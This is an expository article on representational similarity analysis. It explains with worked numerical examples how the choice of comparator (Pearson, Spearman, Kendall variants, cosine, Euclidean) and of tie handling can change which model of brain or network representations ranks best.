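# Comparing representational dissimilarity matrices with Pearson, Spearman, Kendall, cosine and Euclidean measures

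## How two systems are compared through their dissimilarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems respond to the same set of stimuli. The systems can be two brain regions, the brains of two species, a brain region and a layer of an artificial neural network, or two networks. For each system, the analyst builds a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table with one number for each pair of stimuli. The number is large when the system responds to the two stimuli very differently. Two systems with matching RDMs draw the same distinctions among the stimuli, even if they have little else in common.

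Researchers often use RSA to choose between models. They record a brain region's responses to some images, run the same images through several candidate networks, and see which network's RDM is closest to the brain region's. They can measure closeness with the Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation, cosine similarity, or Euclidean distance. These measures can rank the same candidates differently, so a finding that one model is more brain-like than another may depend on the measure as well as on the models.

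*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) compares networks trained to sort images into 2 to 64 broad classes with networks trained on the usual 1,000. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class networks' agreement with high-level visual cortex in humans and monkeys. The main scores were Spearman correlations between RDMs, but a method that does not use RDMs gave similar trends for the brain data.

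### Why the units cannot be matched

We generally can't compare two systems by pairing up their parts, such as neurons, and checking whether the partners respond alike. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) showed that no complete one-to-one pairing exists even within a species, because different individuals have different numbers of neurons.

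Measurement makes it even harder to match a brain's responses to individual units in a network. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygenation in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each average over many neurons, so a voxel has no natural partner among the units of a network layer. Electrode arrays pick up only a sparse sample of the neurons around them. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, treat this averaging and sparse sampling as effects that a brain model has to simulate before it can be compared with data.

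One can estimate a mapping instead, for example by fitting weights that predict each voxel from all the network's features. But Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) point out in *Representational geometry* that this generally takes a separate set of experimental data. RSA avoids the mapping with what they call the "representational dissimilarity trick", which is to compare each response only with other responses in the same system. The rows and columns of the resulting tables are stimuli, which are the same for both systems.

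A small invented example shows the trick at work. Four stimuli, A to D, produce these responses in a region with two voxels and in a network layer with three units:

| Stimulus | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each stimulus can be treated as a point, with the channels as coordinates. In both the region and the layer, A and B are 3 apart, A and C are 5 apart, and A and D are 4 apart. The other three distances also match, so the two RDMs are identical. The RDMs can be compared without matching individual units to voxels.

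An RDM summarizes the whole population's response but doesn't show where in the region a response occurred, a tradeoff that Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* as losing the trees and gaining the forest. An RDM also takes the relative weights of the channels as given, so a network with the right features in the wrong proportions can have an RDM that differs from the brain's. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that deep networks usually need their features reweighted before they match brain responses well.

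### The three steps

The analysis starts with a set of conditions, each a stimulus or group of stimuli with its own row and column in the RDM. Researchers first measure an activity pattern for each condition, which is the list of responses from all measured channels (voxels, neurons or network units). They can read a network's pattern directly from a layer's activations, but they have to estimate a brain's pattern. Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared monkeys and humans by showing both the same 92 images of objects. In two monkeys, they recorded 674 neurons and took each neuron's average firing rate in a 140-millisecond window that began 71 milliseconds after the image appeared. In four humans, they used fMRI and fitted a linear model to separate the overlapping responses to successive images in 316 voxels. All the recordings came from inferior temporal cortex, a region that handles high-level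 object vision.

Next, the analyst fills the RDM by choosing a pattern distance, a measure of how far apart two activity patterns are, and applying it to every pair of conditions. Usually the diagonal is all zeros, since a pattern does not differ from itself, and the lower triangle mirrors the upper one, so the upper triangle contains all the information. Each of the K conditions pairs with K − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so the triangle has K(K − 1)/2 entries. Four conditions give 6 entries, 12 give 66, and the 92 images give 4,186.

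These entries are not independent. Each of the 92 images contributes to 91 of them, so one badly measured pattern distorts 91 values. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore shuffled the image labels 10,000 times and counted how often chance produced an equally good match, rather than applying a textbook significance test to the 4,186 pairs.

In the last step, the analyst writes each upper triangle as a vector, with the pairs in the same order, and computes how well the two vectors agree. Schütt and colleagues call the measure used here an RDM comparator. In the monkey and human data, the Pearson correlation between the two vectors was 0.49. It was 0.51 among pairs of animate objects and only 0.20 among pairs of inanimate ones, so a single overall score can hide a good deal of variation. (Some accounts, including that of Schütt and colleagues, start counting at the RDM and make the statistical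 comparison of models the third step. The procedure is the same.)

### Two choices that share their names

Each analysis thus involves two separate choices, a pattern distance to compare pairs of activity patterns within one RDM and an RDM comparator to compare two finished RDMs. They are easy to confuse because the same terms describe both.

Four pattern distances are common. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two patterns, channel by channel. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it does not change when one pattern is a scaled-up copy of the other. Correlation distance is 1 minus their Pearson correlation across channels, which also removes the average level of each pattern. Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after a rescaling that makes the noise equally large and uncorrelated across channels, so its value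 depends on the noise as well as on the patterns. Two pairs of invented patterns show how far the other three can diverge:

| Pattern distance | (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) | (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.74 | 17.32 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.05 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0 |

Correlation distance is popular partly because it ignores how strongly a region responds overall, which other analyses already cover. But it can mislead when a region hardly responds. Two patterns of pure noise have a correlation near 0, and so a distance near 1, even though they contain no information that distinguishes the two conditions.

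Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson's correlation both to build each RDM and to compare the RDMs. To build each RDM, they correlated the responses to each pair of images across neurons or voxels and subtracted the result from 1. To compare the RDMs, they correlated the dissimilarities across the 4,186 pairs of images, which gave the correlation of 0.49.

Cosine can also be used either to fill the matrices or to compare them. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), which covers twelve language models and 21 emotions, fills each model's matrix with the cosines between pairs of emotion vectors, then compares the matrices using Spearman's correlation. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) instead compares RDMs using the cosine of the angle between the vector of measured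 dissimilarities and the vector that a model predicts.

The same paper uses Euclidean distance inside the RDM, squared and divided by the number of channels so that regions of different sizes can be compared. Nili and colleagues use Euclidean distance between RDMs in their toolbox. They standardize each human subject's RDM, treat each whole RDM as a single point, and look for the central RDM with the smallest average squared Euclidean distance to all of them.

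The pattern distance and the comparator are chosen separately, but one choice can constrain the other. For instance, a cosine comparator only makes sense if a dissimilarity of zero means "no difference", and with noisy data this requires a cross-validated pattern distance.

### Ties, noise and the noise ceiling

A tie occurs when two or more pairs of conditions have the same dissimilarity. The example with voxels and units has three ties, because its distances are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Measured RDMs rarely contain ties, but the RDMs of simple models often contain many. For example, a model that predicts only that objects are close within a category and far apart between categories fills all 4,186 entries for the 92 images with two values. Rank-based comparators differ in how they handle ties.

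Measurement noise is the variation in a measured pattern that is unrelated to the condition. For example, the same image shown in two scanner runs will produce slightly different patterns. Even if two conditions evoke exactly the same true pattern, their measured patterns will differ, so the ordinary Euclidean distance between them will be above zero. Noise therefore tends to increase distances, and it can increase some more than others, for example when one condition has fewer trials.

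Noise also prevents even a correct model from matching an RDM perfectly. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach, given the noise and the differences between subjects. Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the experiment if the best model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1. The ceiling has to use the same comparator as the scores, because the RDM that best represents a group of subjects under Pearson's correlation may not be the best one under Spearman's.

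### How the usual comparator changed

The idea of comparing similarity structures is older than RSA. Kriegeskorte and colleagues trace it to Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman's 1970 work in mathematical psychology, and credit Shimon Edelman with pioneering its use on fMRI patterns in 1998. In November 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini published *Representational similarity analysis*, which gave the method its name and general form. They proposed RDMs as a common format for comparing brain measurements, behavior and computational models, three branches of neuroscience that had been hard to relate quantitatively. The study of monkeys and humans followed a month later.

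That study used Pearson's correlation between RDMs. When Nili and colleagues presented the 2014 toolbox, a free Matlab package that made the method much easier to adopt, they recommended rank correlations instead. They doubted that dissimilarities in a model and in fMRI data should be linearly related, because the scanner may distort the underlying neural distances, so they preferred to test only whether a model predicts the right order of dissimilarities. Diedrichsen and colleagues later based the choice on whether the models are meant to predict the order of the dissimilarities, their relative spacing, or their ratios. By the time van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) presented a new package in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the proposed measures included some that allow for correlated errors among the entries of an RDM.

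All this would be a technicality if every comparator favored the same model. It is easy to construct a case where they do not. Suppose that a brain region separates condition D sharply from three others, and that two models try to predict its RDM:

| | AB | AC | BC | AD | BD | CD | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 | 22 | | |
| Model 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 22 | 21 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
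| Model 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Model 1 reproduces the large gap around D but gets the finer order wrong, while Model 2 gets the order exactly right but misses the size of the gap. Pearson's correlation is higher for Model 1, and Spearman's is higher for Model 2. Both results are valid, because Pearson's correlation is sensitive to the sizes of the dissimilarities and Spearman's uses only their ranks.

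The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, Kendall's tau-a ranked the true model first, while Spearman's correlation ranked two simpler category models significantly above it. But *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people perceive scenes, reports almost no effect from replacing Pearson's correlation with Spearman's. The two versions of its brain maps were virtually identical, with a correlation of 0.99 across brain areas. A researcher with one dataset and a handful of models therefore needs to know when changing the measure is likely to change which model wins.

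## What each measure treats as the same: the mathematics

The cosine similarity between two RDMs is unaffected by their overall scale. Pearson's correlation is also unaffected by adding a constant to every entry, and the rank correlations depend only on the order of the entries. Errors in properties that don't affect a measure don't lower a model's score, so the best-scoring model in a set can depend on the measure used.

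An invented dataset with four conditions has only six entries, few enough to check every score by hand. Three models try to predict them:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 | Entry 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Model A | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| Model B | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Model A equals the data plus 10 in every entry. Model B has the right order, but its one large gap comes after the first entry, whereas the data's comes before the last. Model C is closest to the data's values but reverses the order of the first two entries, and also of the next two.

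### The five formulas

Let x₁ to xₙ be the entries of one RDM vector and y₁ to yₙ those of the other, with means x̄ and ȳ. In the example, n is 6.

| RDM comparator | Formula |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² |
| Cosine similarity | Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²) |
| Pearson's correlation | Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²) |
| Spearman's correlation | 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n³ − n), where dᵢ is the difference between the ranks of xᵢ and yᵢ |
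| Kendall's correlation | (concordant − discordant) / (n(n − 1)/2) |

A Euclidean distance of 0 is a perfect match, and larger distances are worse matches. For the other four measures, higher values are better and the maximum is 1. Pearson correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each vector's mean, and Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks.

Kendall's correlation looks at the entries two at a time. Two entries are concordant if both RDMs put the same one first, and discordant if they disagree. Six entries make 15 such comparisons. Nili and colleagues describe the coefficient loosely as the proportion of consistently ordered pairs, but it also subtracts the discordant ones. Model C has 13 concordant comparisons and 2 discordant ones, so the proportion is 0.87 and Kendall's correlation is 11/15, or 0.73. (The formulas for Spearman and Kendall assume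 that there are no ties.)

### What a model has to get right

Euclidean distance requires a model to predict the exact values. Schütt and colleagues point out that models usually can't do this, because the absolute size of measured distances depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which differs between people and between sessions. The scale of a network's responses can be just as arbitrary. In the earlier example with two voxels and three units, the two RDMs were identical. If every unit responded twice as strongly, all the layer's distances would double and the Euclidean distance between the RDMs would rise from 0 to 10, even though the layer's distances would keep the same proportions. The other four scores would not change.

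Cosine similarity doesn't change when either RDM is multiplied by a positive number, so the model has to predict only the ratios between entries, such as entry 6 being five times entry 1 in the data. Adding a constant to every entry changes these ratios, so the model also has to put zero in the right place.

Pearson's correlation drops the requirement about zero but still requires the model to predict relative intervals. For example, the step from entry 5 to entry 6 must be four times the step from entry 1 to entry 2. Model A predicts these relative intervals correctly even though all its entries are 10 too high. Diedrichsen and colleagues find this tolerance useful when noise has inflated all the distances by the same amount.

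Spearman's and Kendall's correlations depend only on the order of an RDM's entries. Squaring every entry, taking logarithms, or stretching the large values and compressing the small ones leaves both scores unchanged as long as the order stays the same. These changes do affect Pearson's correlation, the cosine and the Euclidean distance. If one RDM contains the dissimilarities in the data and a second contains their squares, the cosine is 0.94 and Pearson's correlation is 0.98, while both rank correlations are exactly 1. This matters in practice because some researchers fill their RDMs with Euclidean distances and others with squared ones.

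| RDM comparator | Changes to one RDM that never affect its score | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | None | Exact values |
| Cosine similarity | Multiplying by a positive number | Ratios |
| Pearson's correlation | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Relative intervals |
| Spearman's and Kendall's correlations | Anything that preserves the order | Order |

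rsatoolbox's *Comparing RDMs*, a documentation page for a Python package, arranges the comparators in this way, with each step dropping an assumption, and describes the rank correlations as the lowest bar for a relationship. A model with a perfect score on one row of the table will have a perfect score on every row below it. But this doesn't hold for imperfect scores. Model C has a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the data and a Spearman correlation of only 0.89, because its swaps are small in size but count in full as errors of order.

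An analyst who knows what a comparator ignores can skip corrections that would not affect the result. Vectors inside language models often point in broadly similar directions, a property known as anisotropy, which raises the cosines between them. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* considers correcting for this with a linear normalization of each RDM, but leaves the cosines as they are because the correction could not change either Spearman's or Pearson's correlation. The paper also fills its matrices with similarities instead of dissimilarities. This doesn't change the correlations either, because replacing each similarity s with 1 − s reverses the order in both matrices, and the two reversals cancel out. Either the normalization or the use of similarities could have changed the results if cosine had been the RDM comparator.

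The name RSA can hide which measure was used to compare the dissimilarity matrices. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reexamines whether different neural networks converge on similar representations, defines RSA as Spearman's correlation between the matrices' upper triangles. On this definition, two networks are similar if they rank the pairs of inputs in the same order of dissimilarity, however much the values differ.

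### How the three models score

The five comparators produce three different verdicts on the same data:

| RDM comparator | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 24.5 | 6.1 | 2.0 | C |
| Cosine similarity | 0.953 | 0.965 | 0.989 | C |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 | A |
| Spearman's correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.886 | A and B |
| Kendall's correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.733 | A and B |

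Model A is off by 10 in all six entries, so its Euclidean distance is √600. Model B is off by 1 in one entry and by 3 in four others, which gives √37. Model C is off by 1 in four entries, which gives √4 = 2.

For cosine similarity, the squared entries add up to 190 for the data, 1,390 for A, 331 for B and 190 for C. The products of the data with each model add up to 490 for A, 242 for B and 188 for C. Model A's score is therefore 490/√(190 × 1,390), and the others follow in the same way. Multiplying Model A's predictions by about 0.35, the best multiplier, reduces their Euclidean distance to the data from 24.5 to 4.2. No multiplier can undo the added 10, so the rescaled predictions run only from 4.2 to 7.1, whereas the data run from 2 to 10.

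Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's mean before comparing them. The data have a mean of 5, so they become (−3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 5), with squares that add up to 40. Model A becomes the same vector, so its correlation with the data is 1. Model C scores 38/40 = 0.95. Model B scores lowest, at 37/√(40 × 50.8) ≈ 0.82, because most of its variation is in the wrong place.

Models A and B both have rank correlations of 1, so these measures treat them as the same. Four entries in model C are each one rank out of place, so its Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/210.

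Model B comes last under Pearson's correlation but ties for first under the rank correlations, so its place depends on whether the sizes of the dissimilarities should count.

Scores from different measures are not interchangeable. Model A has a cosine of 0.953 with these data, but a model that gives all six entries the same value, and so predicts no structure, still has a cosine of 0.889. Cosines are high whenever all the entries are positive and not too unequal. Adding 10 to every entry in both the data and Model B would raise their cosine from 0.965 to 0.995 but leave their Pearson correlation at 0.82.

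### Euclidean distance after rescaling and centering

Although Euclidean distance and Pearson's correlation choose different models, they differ only in how the analyst prepares the vectors. Suppose that the analyst divides each RDM vector by its length, so that its squared entries add up to 1. For two such vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 × cosine.

The squared distance falls steadily as the cosine rises, so the two always rank models in the same order. If the analyst subtracts the mean before dividing by the length, the same derivation gives 2 − 2 × Pearson's correlation. The example confirms both results:

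| Euclidean distance from the data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors as given | 24.5 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Scaled to unit length | 0.305 | 0.265 | 0.145 |
| Centered, then scaled to unit length | 0 | 0.599 | 0.316 |

The second row gives the same ranking of the models as cosine, and the third gives the same ranking as Pearson's correlation. The order of the two steps matters, because an analyst who scaled first and centered second would get 0.289 for Model A and 0.145 for Model C, and would choose C.

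The rank correlations fit the same scheme. Replacing the entries with their ranks before centering and scaling gives the same ranking as Spearman's correlation. For Kendall's correlation, each RDM becomes a list of plus and minus signs, one for each pair of entries, showing which entry is larger. If there are no ties, the cosine between two such lists is Kendall's correlation.

A paper that reports Euclidean distances between RDMs may therefore be using Pearson's correlation in effect. For example, the toolbox of Nili and colleagues standardizes each subject's RDM before searching for a central RDM. The RDM with the smallest average squared distance to the subjects' RDMs, once standardized itself, then also has the highest average Pearson correlation with them.

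### Large distances and large misorderings

Pearson's correlation adds up products of deviations from the mean, so an entry far from the mean can count for much more than the rest. In the data, entry 6 lies 5 above the mean and contributes 25 of the total sum of squares of 40. Removing it would lower Model C's correlation from 0.95 to 0.80 and raise Model B's from 0.82 to 0.91, so Model B would rank above Model C.

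In a more extreme case, the last entry is 100 in both the data and the model, and the model predicts the other five in reverse order, as 6, 5, 4, 3, 2. Pearson's correlation is 0.997 and the cosine is 0.998, but Spearman's correlation is −0.14 and Kendall's is −0.33.

A single entry can't dominate an RDM with thousands of entries, but one unusual condition produces many large entries at once. If one of the 92 images in the monkey and human study had evoked a pattern far from all the others, 91 of the 4,186 entries would have been large. It may be right for these entries to count heavily, because a model that predicts a real separation in the brain region between that image and the rest has captured something important. But if the response to the image was just measured badly, the heavy weight distorts the comparison.

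Spearman's and Kendall's correlations both limit the influence of extreme values, but Kendall's counts every discordant comparison equally, whereas Spearman's weights each one by the number of ranks that separate the two entries in the data. This weighting arises because the squared rank differences always add up to twice the sum of those gaps. Two more models of the original data show the effect. Model D, which predicts (5, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10), moves the smallest entry up to fourth place and leaves the others in order. Model E, which predicts (4, 3, 2, 6, 5, 10), has more discordant comparisons, but most are between entries with neighboring ranks in the data.

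| | Discordant comparisons | Sum of the rank gaps | Kendall | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 3 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Model E | 4 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

Kendall's correlation is higher for D, which has fewer mistakes, while Spearman's is higher for E, which has smaller ones. Kendall's values also tend to be closer to zero than Spearman's. For weakly related, normally distributed data, they are about two-thirds as large, so a Kendall correlation of 0.2 and a Spearman correlation of 0.3 can describe the same degree of agreement.

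### The argument over assuming linearity

Nili and colleagues argued for using ranks in their toolbox because we should expect a linear relationship between a model's RDM and the measured one only if the model also captures any nonlinear distortion by the scanner. Most models don't, because they describe only the neural geometry.

Suppose that Model B is the true neural geometry, and that the scanner compresses some differences and stretches others, so that the measured RDM is (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10). Pearson's correlation with the measured RDM would then be higher for Model C (0.95) than for Model B (0.82), even though Model B is correct. Both rank correlations would be 1 for Model B.

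Similar reasoning applies when the two RDMs use different pattern distances. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* compares the neural responses to stimuli at different places on a screen with the physical distances between those places. The neural RDM contains correlation distances, which can't exceed 2, and the physical RDM contains Euclidean distances, which have no upper limit. The study uses Spearman's correlation because it does not assume a linear relationship, and there is little reason to expect one between these distances.

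But rank correlations are unaffected only by distortions that preserve the order of the distances, and a distortion of individual voxels may change that order. Suppose that four conditions produce neural activity of 0, 4, 16 and 25 in a region with a single voxel, and that the voxel's signal is the square root of the activity. The measured values are 0, 2, 4 and 5. The first two conditions were 4 apart and are now 2 apart, while the last two were 9 apart and are now 1 apart. The order of these two distances has reversed, even though the voxel's response always rises with activity, so a correct model would get a lower rank correlation.

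The argument against ranks is that they discard magnitudes that a model may have predicted correctly. Neither rank correlation rewards Model A for reproducing every interval exactly or penalizes Model B for getting them wrong. Rank correlations also treat a swap of two neighboring entries the same whether their values are close or far apart. A model that swapped the 2 and the 3 in the data would have a Spearman correlation of 0.94, and so would a model that swapped the 6 and the 10. Pearson's correlation would be 0.98 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

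In *Stability of representational geometry across a wide range of fMRI activity levels*, Arbuckle, Yokoi and colleagues (2018) tested one way in which fMRI magnitudes could mislead. If highly active voxels saturate, the ratios among the distances should change as a region becomes more active. Eight people pressed one finger at a time, at four rates from 0.3 to 2.6 presses per second. For each rate, the researchers built an RDM from the 10 cross-validated distances between the activity patterns for the five fingers. They compared the RDMs across rates using cosine similarity, which they call a Pearson correlation without subtracting the mean.

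Average activity in the primary motor and somatosensory areas rose nearly fivefold from the slowest rate to the fastest, but the RDMs hardly changed. Their average cosine across rates was 0.92 in the motor area and 0.94 in the somatosensory area. Cosines between positive vectors tend to be high, so these figures alone are weak evidence. The comparison with the noise ceiling is stronger evidence. Arbuckle and colleagues used split halves of the data to estimate how similar the RDMs would look if the true patterns were identical, and in each area only one of the six pairs of rates fell significantly below that level. The shortfalls were small, averaging 0.027, and the slowest and fastest rates did not differ significantly. In visual cortex, the slower rates produced too little activity for a reliable test, but the RDMs for the two fastest rates had a cosine of 0.90.

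Arbuckle and colleagues conclude that researchers can interpret the ratios between distances, and that using these ratios gives more powerful tests than using ranks. To support the claim about power, they cite Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), who used simulated data to compare RSA with two other ways of testing models of brain representations.

The experiment weakens the case for ranks but does not settle it. It shows that the geometry is stable as activity rises, but a stable geometry can still be wrong. The square-root voxel, for example, would pass this test. If the neural activity behind every condition rose fivefold, all the squared distances in the measured RDM would also rise fivefold, so the wrong ratios would stay the same at every pressing rate. Arbuckle and colleagues warn that voxels average over many neurons, so fMRI underrepresents fine-grained patterns and overrepresents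 coarse ones. They add that the fMRI signal mostly reflects the input to a region, while electrodes record its output. Ranks do not reliably fix either problem, since both problems can change the order of the distances as well as their ratios.

A third position is that only some of the differences in magnitude and order should count. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, starts from how well one could tell two conditions apart from their noisy patterns. Conditions that are very close are practically indistinguishable, and conditions that are far apart are almost perfectly distinguishable, so one can learn little about the information in a region from differences among the smallest distances or among the largest. Ranks preserve all of these differences. Lin instead sets distances below a lower bound to 0 and those above an upper bound to 1,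 and scales those in between linearly. With bounds of 3 and 6, the data in the example become (0, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1). Model C's swap of the first two entries then does not worsen its fit to the data, but its swap of the next two still does.

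## Ties: why category models can win under the wrong rank correlation

Lin's bounds turn many different distances into exactly 0 or 1, which creates ties. A category model creates many more because it has only two values, one for pairs within a category and one for pairs between categories. It predicts no order among entries that share a value. A rank correlation needs a rule for ties, and under several of the usual rules, a category model can outscore the more detailed model that generated the data.

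Suppose that conditions A, B and C are animals and D is a tool. The true model orders all six pairs. The data match it except that noise has moved AD from fourth place to sixth:

| | AB | AC | BC | AD | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Category model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Four of the six coefficients below prefer the category model:

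| RDM comparator | True model | Category model | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.829 | 0.878 | Category |
| Spearman's correlation, average ranks | 0.829 | 0.878 | Category |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.733 | 0.775 | Category |
| Kendall's tau-c | 0.733 | 1.000 | Category |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.733 | 0.600 | True |
| Spearman's rho-a | 0.829 | 0.771 | True |

### How each coefficient handles a tie

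The six entries make 15 comparisons. The category model gets 9 of them right, because every pair that includes the tool has a larger dissimilarity than every pair of animals. It ties the other 6. The true model gets the same 9 right, and it gets 4 of the other 6 right and 2 wrong.

Tau-a is the Kendall formula given earlier, (concordant − discordant) / all comparisons. A tie adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator, so the category model scores 9/15 and the true model scores (13 − 2)/15.

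Tau-b removes the ties from the denominator. If N is the number of comparisons, and Tx and Ty are the numbers of comparisons between tied entries in the two RDMs, then

tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √((N − Tx)(N − Ty)).

The data contain no ties, so the category model scores 9/√(9 × 15) = 0.775, up from 0.600 because of the six predictions it does not make. Tau-c goes further by rescaling the result according to the number of distinct values in whichever RDM has fewer. The category model has only two, and its tau-c score is perfect.

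Urbano and Marrero (2017) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* that tau-a and tau-b were designed for different problems. Tau-a measures an observer's accuracy against a true order without ties, so a tie in the observer's ranking counts as a failure to see a real difference. Tau-b measures agreement between two observers when no true order is available, and it leaves out pairs that either observer tied. Testing a model against a brain region is closer to the first problem, because the measured RDM rarely has ties and the model is supposed to explain its order.

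The usual Spearman correlation gives tied entries the average of the ranks they occupy. The category model's ranks are therefore 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, and their Pearson correlation with the data's ranks is 0.878. The earlier shortcut formula, which is valid only without ties, would wrongly give 0.886. Pearson's correlation on the original values is also 0.878, because the data here are already ranks and the model's values of 1 and 2 are simply rescaled to 2 and 5.

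Rho-a is the average Spearman correlation when ties are broken at random. The category model's ties can be broken in 36 ways, and the average Spearman correlation across them is 0.771. Tau-a is likewise the average Kendall correlation when ties are broken at random. In an example by Urbano and Marrero with three tied items out of six, the six possible orders have Kendall correlations from 0.2 to 0.6, and their average is 0.4, which equals tau-a.

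### Why it pays to skip the hard comparisons

Noise is most likely to reverse the order of two dissimilarities when their values are close. A category model predicts ties for many of these close pairs and keeps the comparisons across the large gap between categories, which are easy to get right. A correlation coefficient that corrects for ties therefore scores the category model mainly on easy comparisons, while the detailed model's score also depends on the hard ones.

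In the example, noise could scramble the order within each group of three entries completely but leave the two groups apart. This gives 36 equally likely datasets, and the two models can be scored on each:

| RDM comparator | True model higher | Equal | Category model higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's and Spearman's correlations | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| Tau-b | 5 | 0 | 31 |
| Tau-c | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| Tau-a | 13 | 10 | 13 |
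| Rho-a | 13 | 10 | 13 |

These data contain no information about the order within the groups, so they give no reason to prefer either model. Only under tau-a and rho-a does each model win equally often. Schütt and colleagues consider tau-a valid for models with ties because, on average, it does not score tied predictions higher than a random ordering of the same entries.

A category model gains just as much from skipping comparisons in a big RDM. If 92 images split evenly into two categories, their 4,186 dissimilarities make about 8.8 million comparisons, and a category model ties half of them. If all the between-category distances in the data are larger than all the within-category ones, the category model has a tau-b of 0.71. To beat it, the true model would have to get about 71% of the comparisons that the category model ties right, whereas under tau-a more than 50% would be enough.

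Ranking makes the problem worse. Suppose the true distances are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 within a category and 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 between categories. Their ranks are 1 to 6, so a difference of 0.1 within a group counts as much as the gap of 3.8 between the groups. With moderate noise, the order within each group is close to random. Over many repeated measurements, the small distances each have an average rank close to 2 and the large ones close to 5, which are the ranks the category model predicts.

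Pearson's correlation does not have this systematic problem if the noise only adds symmetric errors to the dissimilarities. The measured values are then correct on average, and the true model beats any given rival in more than half of all datasets, though it can still lose in a single dataset, as it does in the example. In the lecture slides *Advanced topics in RSA*, Kriegeskorte reports simulations at different noise levels in which tau-a chose the true model over a simplified one more often than Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, tau-b or tau-c did.

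### The demonstration with 92 images

The simulation that Nili and colleagues published with their 2014 toolbox shows how misleading the result can be in a realistic analysis. They built a true RDM for 92 images by combining a measured RDM from human inferior temporal cortex with a category model's RDM. The true RDM had two main clusters, for animate and inanimate objects, and a smaller cluster for faces. They then found 92 patterns across 100 simulated channels that reproduced this RDM, and added separate random noise for each of 12 simulated subjects.

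Under Kendall's tau-a, the true model scored significantly higher than every other candidate and was the only one to reach the noise ceiling. A category model with some extra structure among the animate objects came second. Under Spearman's correlation, two category models scored significantly higher than the true model, and all three were within the noise ceiling range.

Neither of the usual safeguards, the significance test and the noise ceiling, revealed the mistake. The test compared the models' scores across subjects, but tied predictions have an advantage in every subject, so testing more people would only make the wrong result look more certain. A researcher who saw a category model reach the noise ceiling would conclude that there was nothing left to explain.

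The simulation used a single true RDM built partly from a category model, so the category models had an unusually good chance of winning. The simulation shows that the error can occur, but not how often.

Nili and colleagues also compared the two coefficients on fMRI data from four people who had seen the 92 images. Spearman's correlation again favored the category models. Nobody knows the true model of these data, so the comparison can show that the coefficient affects the ranking of the models, but it can't show which ranking is right.

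### Why rho-a was proposed in place of tau-a

Rho-a has a simple formula. Without ties, the ranks in each RDM are the numbers from 1 to n, with a mean of (n + 1)/2 and squared deviations that add up to (n³ − n)/12. Let x and y be the two vectors of ranks, and x·y the sum of the products of their entries. Spearman's correlation is then

(x·y − n(n + 1)²/4) / ((n³ − n)/12) = 12(x·y)/(n³ − n) − 3(n + 1)/(n − 1).

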